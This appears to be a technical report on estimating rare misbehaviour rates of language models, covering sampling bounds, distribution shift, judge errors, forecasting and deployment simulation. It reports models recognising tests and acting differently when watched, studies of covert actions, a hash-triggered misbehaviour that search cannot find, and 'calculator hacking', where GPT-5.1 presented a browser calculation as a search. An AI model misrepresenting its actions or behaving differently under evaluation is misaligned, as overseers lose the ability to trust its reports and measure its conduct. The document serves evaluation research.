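A single response that shows the behaviour is enough to establish that the model can produce it, even if the evaluator found the prompt with an optimiser or a Markov chain that mixed badly. The evaluator should save that response, because if a prompt produces the behaviour in one of every 1,000 responses on average, there is about a 90% chance that the next 100 responses won't show it.

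A claim that a model is sensitive to wording needs a comparison with chance. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, measure the total variation distance between the distributions of responses to an original and an altered prompt. If a model picks between two answers with equal probability, and the evaluator draws 100 responses to each prompt, the average distance is about 0.06 even when the wording has no effect. They resample the responses to estimate this uncertainty. They also treat every result as conditional on the model, the prompt and the configuration, so a finding near one seed doesn't carry over to another seed or to the next version of the model.

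The ranking of two models can depend on the distribution of prompts, although comparing them looks easier than measuring either one because some measurement errors affect both. Suppose model A fails on 2% of coding prompts and 0.1% of others, while model B fails on 0.5% of all prompts. A fails about twice as often as B if half the prompts involve code, but less often than B if only a tenth do.

Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5 model to the next. A representative sample of conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, while a test set of prompts that had caused failures before did so in 7, about as well as a coin toss.

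### Absence

If a behaviour has rate P, the chance that n independent draws contain no case is (1 − P)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᴾ. That chance falls to 5% when nP = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n draws without a case, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 3,000 draws the limit is 0.1%, which still allows a million cases in a billion queries. If the scorer catches half of the cases, the limit doubles.

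For a chain, n has to be the effective sample size. A chain of 30,000 steps with an effective sample size of 300 gives a limit of 1%, not the 0.01% that counting every step would give. A behaviour that never appeared has no variation from which to compute an effective sample size, so the evaluator has to use one computed for another quantity, such as the average score, and assume that it applies. If the chain couldn't reach the prompts that produce the behaviour, that assumption fails and the limit may be wrong by any amount.

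A chain that favours high scores can give a tighter limit, but only with a further assumption. Suppose its effective sample size is 300 and it finds no case, so the behaviour's share under the sampling target is below 1%. Suppose also that every prompt that can show the behaviour is at least 1,000 times as likely under the sampling target as under the reference. The rate under the reference is then below 1 in 100,000, which direct sampling would need 300,000 draws to establish. But this second assumption may be impossible to verify for a behaviour nobody has observed.

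Williams and colleagues predicted that ChatGPT traffic with GPT-5.4 would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour at a rate of 2.86 × 10⁻⁵ or more. For the 700,000 conversations they sampled, 3/n is 4.3 × 10⁻⁶. Their threshold is almost seven times higher because they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types.

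The audit found none. The weak point is the assumption of perfect recall at ten or more cases. The main evidence for it is a retrospective test in which the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. That test covered only one behaviour, which was fairly common.

### A behaviour that no search can find

Wu and Hilton give an example in which finding an input that produces a particular output is computationally infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits. A Markov chain can't approach the right prompt in stages, because changing a single character gives an unrelated hash. But treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷, for the probability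 of the output.

A rate that small is not a practical concern, but the same construction works for larger rates. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first 32 bits of its prompt's hash are zero. The rate is 1 in 4.3 billion, so at a billion queries a day the failure would occur about every four days. A sampler making a million calls would have a 0.02% chance of finding it. Someone who understood the mechanism would know the rate without seeing a failure.

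A failed search therefore rules out little beyond rates above 3/n. The example is also one reason Wu and Hilton remain interested in estimating rates from a model's activations, even though importance sampling did better on their benchmark. Estimating rates this way is difficult because a language model's mechanism is mostly unknown, so the evaluator has to guess which parts of it can be treated as random.

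### From the reference distribution to real use

Let r(x) be the probability of prompt x in real use and f(x) its elicitation probability. If real use makes no prompt more than c times as likely as the reference distribution does, then r(x) ≤ c · p(x) for every x, and

rate in use = Σ r(x) · f(x) ≤ c · Σ p(x) · f(x) = c · P.

So the rate can rise at most c-fold. With P = 10⁻⁶ and c = 1,000, the rate in use is at most 10⁻³.

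The true rate may be far lower. If r gives weight only to prompts that p also covers, the rate changes by a factor equal to the average of r(x)/p(x) over the failures under the reference distribution. This factor reaches c only if every failure falls on a prompt that is c times as likely under r as under p. For the mixed-script strings that Eshra and colleagues sampled, the ratio is probably close to zero because hardly anyone types such things. (Their estimates also shifted with the choice of surrogate.) Reading the sampled failures and asking who would send such prompts is a crude but useful check.

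c is usually unknown, because there is no formula for the probabilities of real prompts. Small differences per token also multiply over the length of a prompt. If real users make each token at most 1.1 times as likely as a reference language model does, c can be as high as 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14,000 for prompts of 100 tokens. For 200 tokens it can be 190 million, and the limit for P = 10⁻⁶ is then above 1, so it excludes nothing.

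If real users send even one prompt that has no probability under the reference, c is infinite. This happens with any template, and with a reference limited to correctly spelled English. The evaluator can still bound the rate in use if such prompts are rare. When a share δ of real prompts has no probability under the reference or exceeds the ratio c, the rate is at most cP + δ. With δ = 1%, the limit in the example rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and these prompts account for nearly all of it.

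Wu and Hilton suggest a reference distribution wide enough to give some probability to any possible deployment prompt. This would make c finite, but it could still be enormous. If c were 10⁹, showing that the rate in use is below 1 in a million would require a rate under the reference distribution below 10⁻¹⁵, which is far lower than any rate in their benchmark.

### Judge errors at low rates

All of this assumes that the scores are correct. If a judge flags every harmful response and 0.1% of harmless ones, and the true rate of harmful responses is 10⁻⁵, then in a million responses it will flag about 10 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones. About 99% of the flags will be false, and the flagged rate will be about 100 times the true rate.

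The judge's errors also make it harder to compare models. If a second model has twice the true rate, the flagged rates are 0.101% and 0.102%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the evaluator needs about 160 million responses from each model. With a perfect judge, 2.4 million would be enough.

A chain that moves toward higher judge scores also collects false flags. If a false flag scores as high as a true case, it gets the same extra weight, so about 99% of the flagged prompts the chain visits are still harmless. The share can be higher if small edits reach false flags more easily than true cases. Reweighting doesn't help, because it recovers the rate of flags under the reference distribution, not the rate of true cases. Subset simulation would likewise give a precise estimate of the flag rate.

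Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, deal with a similar gap between flags and true cases. Their program flags a query when its activations in a safety model lie close enough to those of known failures. They take labelled failures, such as those a judge has identified, as the truth, and convert the rate of flags into the rate of failures with the formula

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall,

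where precision is the share of flags that are true and recall is the share of true cases that the program flags. The same formula can correct a judge's own errors if people's labels serve as the truth. In the example it gives 0.00101 × 0.0099 / 1 = 10⁻⁵. But the precision has to come from the distribution in question. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the same judge would have a precision of 99.9%, and the "corrected" rate would remain 100 times too high.

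*SCARCE* applies subset simulation to a population of users in which a stated share is adversarial. When that share was at least 1 in 1,000, the paper's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Wang and colleagues report that when the share is small, the main source of error is harmless queries that pass the threshold, much as false flags are in the example.

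Measuring the judge's false-positive rate and subtracting it is hardly practical at these rates. To estimate the true rate to within 30%, the evaluator would have to know the false-positive rate to within 0.0003 percentage points, which would require running the judge on over 100 million harmless responses. Having people read all 1,010 flags and count the ten that are real is much less work.

### Prompts that look like tests

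Models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models classify transcripts from evaluations and from deployment. The chance that a model rated a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model in each closed family did best.

Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast with GPT-5.2, which classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

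A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In all six open models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares evaluations with deployment on how often the model mentions being tested, but doesn't treat silence as evidence that the model is unaware.

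The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Li and colleagues cite several studies that shifted safety-relevant behaviour by altering the activations linked to recognition. However, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which mentions of testing had limited effect, and another in which only 5 of 25 models had a gap in compliance above 1%. The latter result isn't very reassuring about rare behaviour, because one percentage point is 1,000 times a rate of 10⁻⁵.

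Perturbed prompts probably vary in how artificial they look. Typos may resemble real use, while rigid templates and half-edited questions may reveal that the prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formatting and formal, sterile questions among the cues that models detect. Paraphrasing may not be enough to remove such cues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the signals remained after rewriting.

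Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.01% of the prompts it recognises as tests and on 0.1% of others. If it recognises 90% of a sampler's prompts, the measured rate is 0.019%. If it recognises 5% of real prompts, its rate in use is 0.096%, five times as high. The measured rate would instead be too high if the model behaved worse on prompts it recognised as tests. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could do so because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

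The limit cP still holds if the model can recognise tests, because exactly the same input, including the system prompt and tools, has the same elicitation probability wherever it comes from. But recognition can concentrate the failures on realistic prompts, which an artificial reference distribution makes rare, so the rate in use may be close to c times the measured rate. It also complicates claims of sensitivity, since a new wording may change a response only by making the prompt look more or less like a test. The evaluator can at least ask the model to classify both the sampled prompts and a set of real ones as tests or real use, and report the share of each set classified as tests next to the measured rate.

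### Forecasting from the highest elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast what a large deployment will bring out from a test too small to show it. Their method works like this:

1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability e of each, from the model's output probabilities or by repeated sampling.
2. Convert each to ψ = −ln(−ln e), which spreads out the small values.
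3. Take the ten highest values of ψ and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 query. On this line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the query becomes ten times rarer. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the 1-in-10,000 query and 1.7% for the 1-in-100,000 query.

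In most of the experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, and the behaviour measured was a response containing harmful information. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

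Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method was better at forecasting the share of queries that exceed a given elicitation probability. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 queries, were off by a factor of about six on average.

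The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which amounts to c = 1. It accounts for the difference in the number of queries, but not for any difference in the kind of query. A separate cluster of failures, such as those caused by one unusual phrase, would not affect the ten highest values if the phrase was missing from the sample. The queries must also be independent draws. Using prompts from a chain that favours high scores would make extreme queries look far more common than they are.

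### Simulating a deployment

Williams and colleagues deal with the difference in kind by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the model that OpenAI plans to release write the next response. Automated graders then label the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders label real traffic to check the forecast.

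OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and model. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and an actual rate of 35.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, they were more accurate for 8.

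The same graders produce the forecast and the check, so a consistent grading error would affect both. Agreement between the forecast and the check shows that the simulation resembles deployment, but it doesn't show that the graders are right.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real service. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This roughly indicates how much changes in real prompts matter between releases, and it is far smaller than the values of c that an artificial reference distribution might require. The simulated conversations were also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests.

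Outside evaluators don't have access to recent private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, slightly better than chance.

The two methods have almost opposite strengths:

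| | Highest elicitation probabilities | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mostly written by a language model | Real conversations |
| Typical error | Factor of 50 for the highest elicitation probability | Factor of 1.5 for the rate |
| Behaviour absent from the sample | Forecast by extending a line | No usable forecast |
| Main assumption | Deployment queries follow the same distribution, and the line continues | Future conversations resemble recent ones |

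OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 simulated responses would contain one case on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. Forecasts for somewhat more common behaviours are still based on very few cases. The forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000, which would be two or three cases in a sample of that size. The actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

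Williams and colleagues suggest reaching rarer failures by oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. This is importance sampling with real conversations as the reference distribution. A Markov chain over the logged conversations could do the sampling. The factor c would then cover only the change in use since OpenAI collected the conversations. It could still be infinite if the new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, because users will then send prompts that are in no log.
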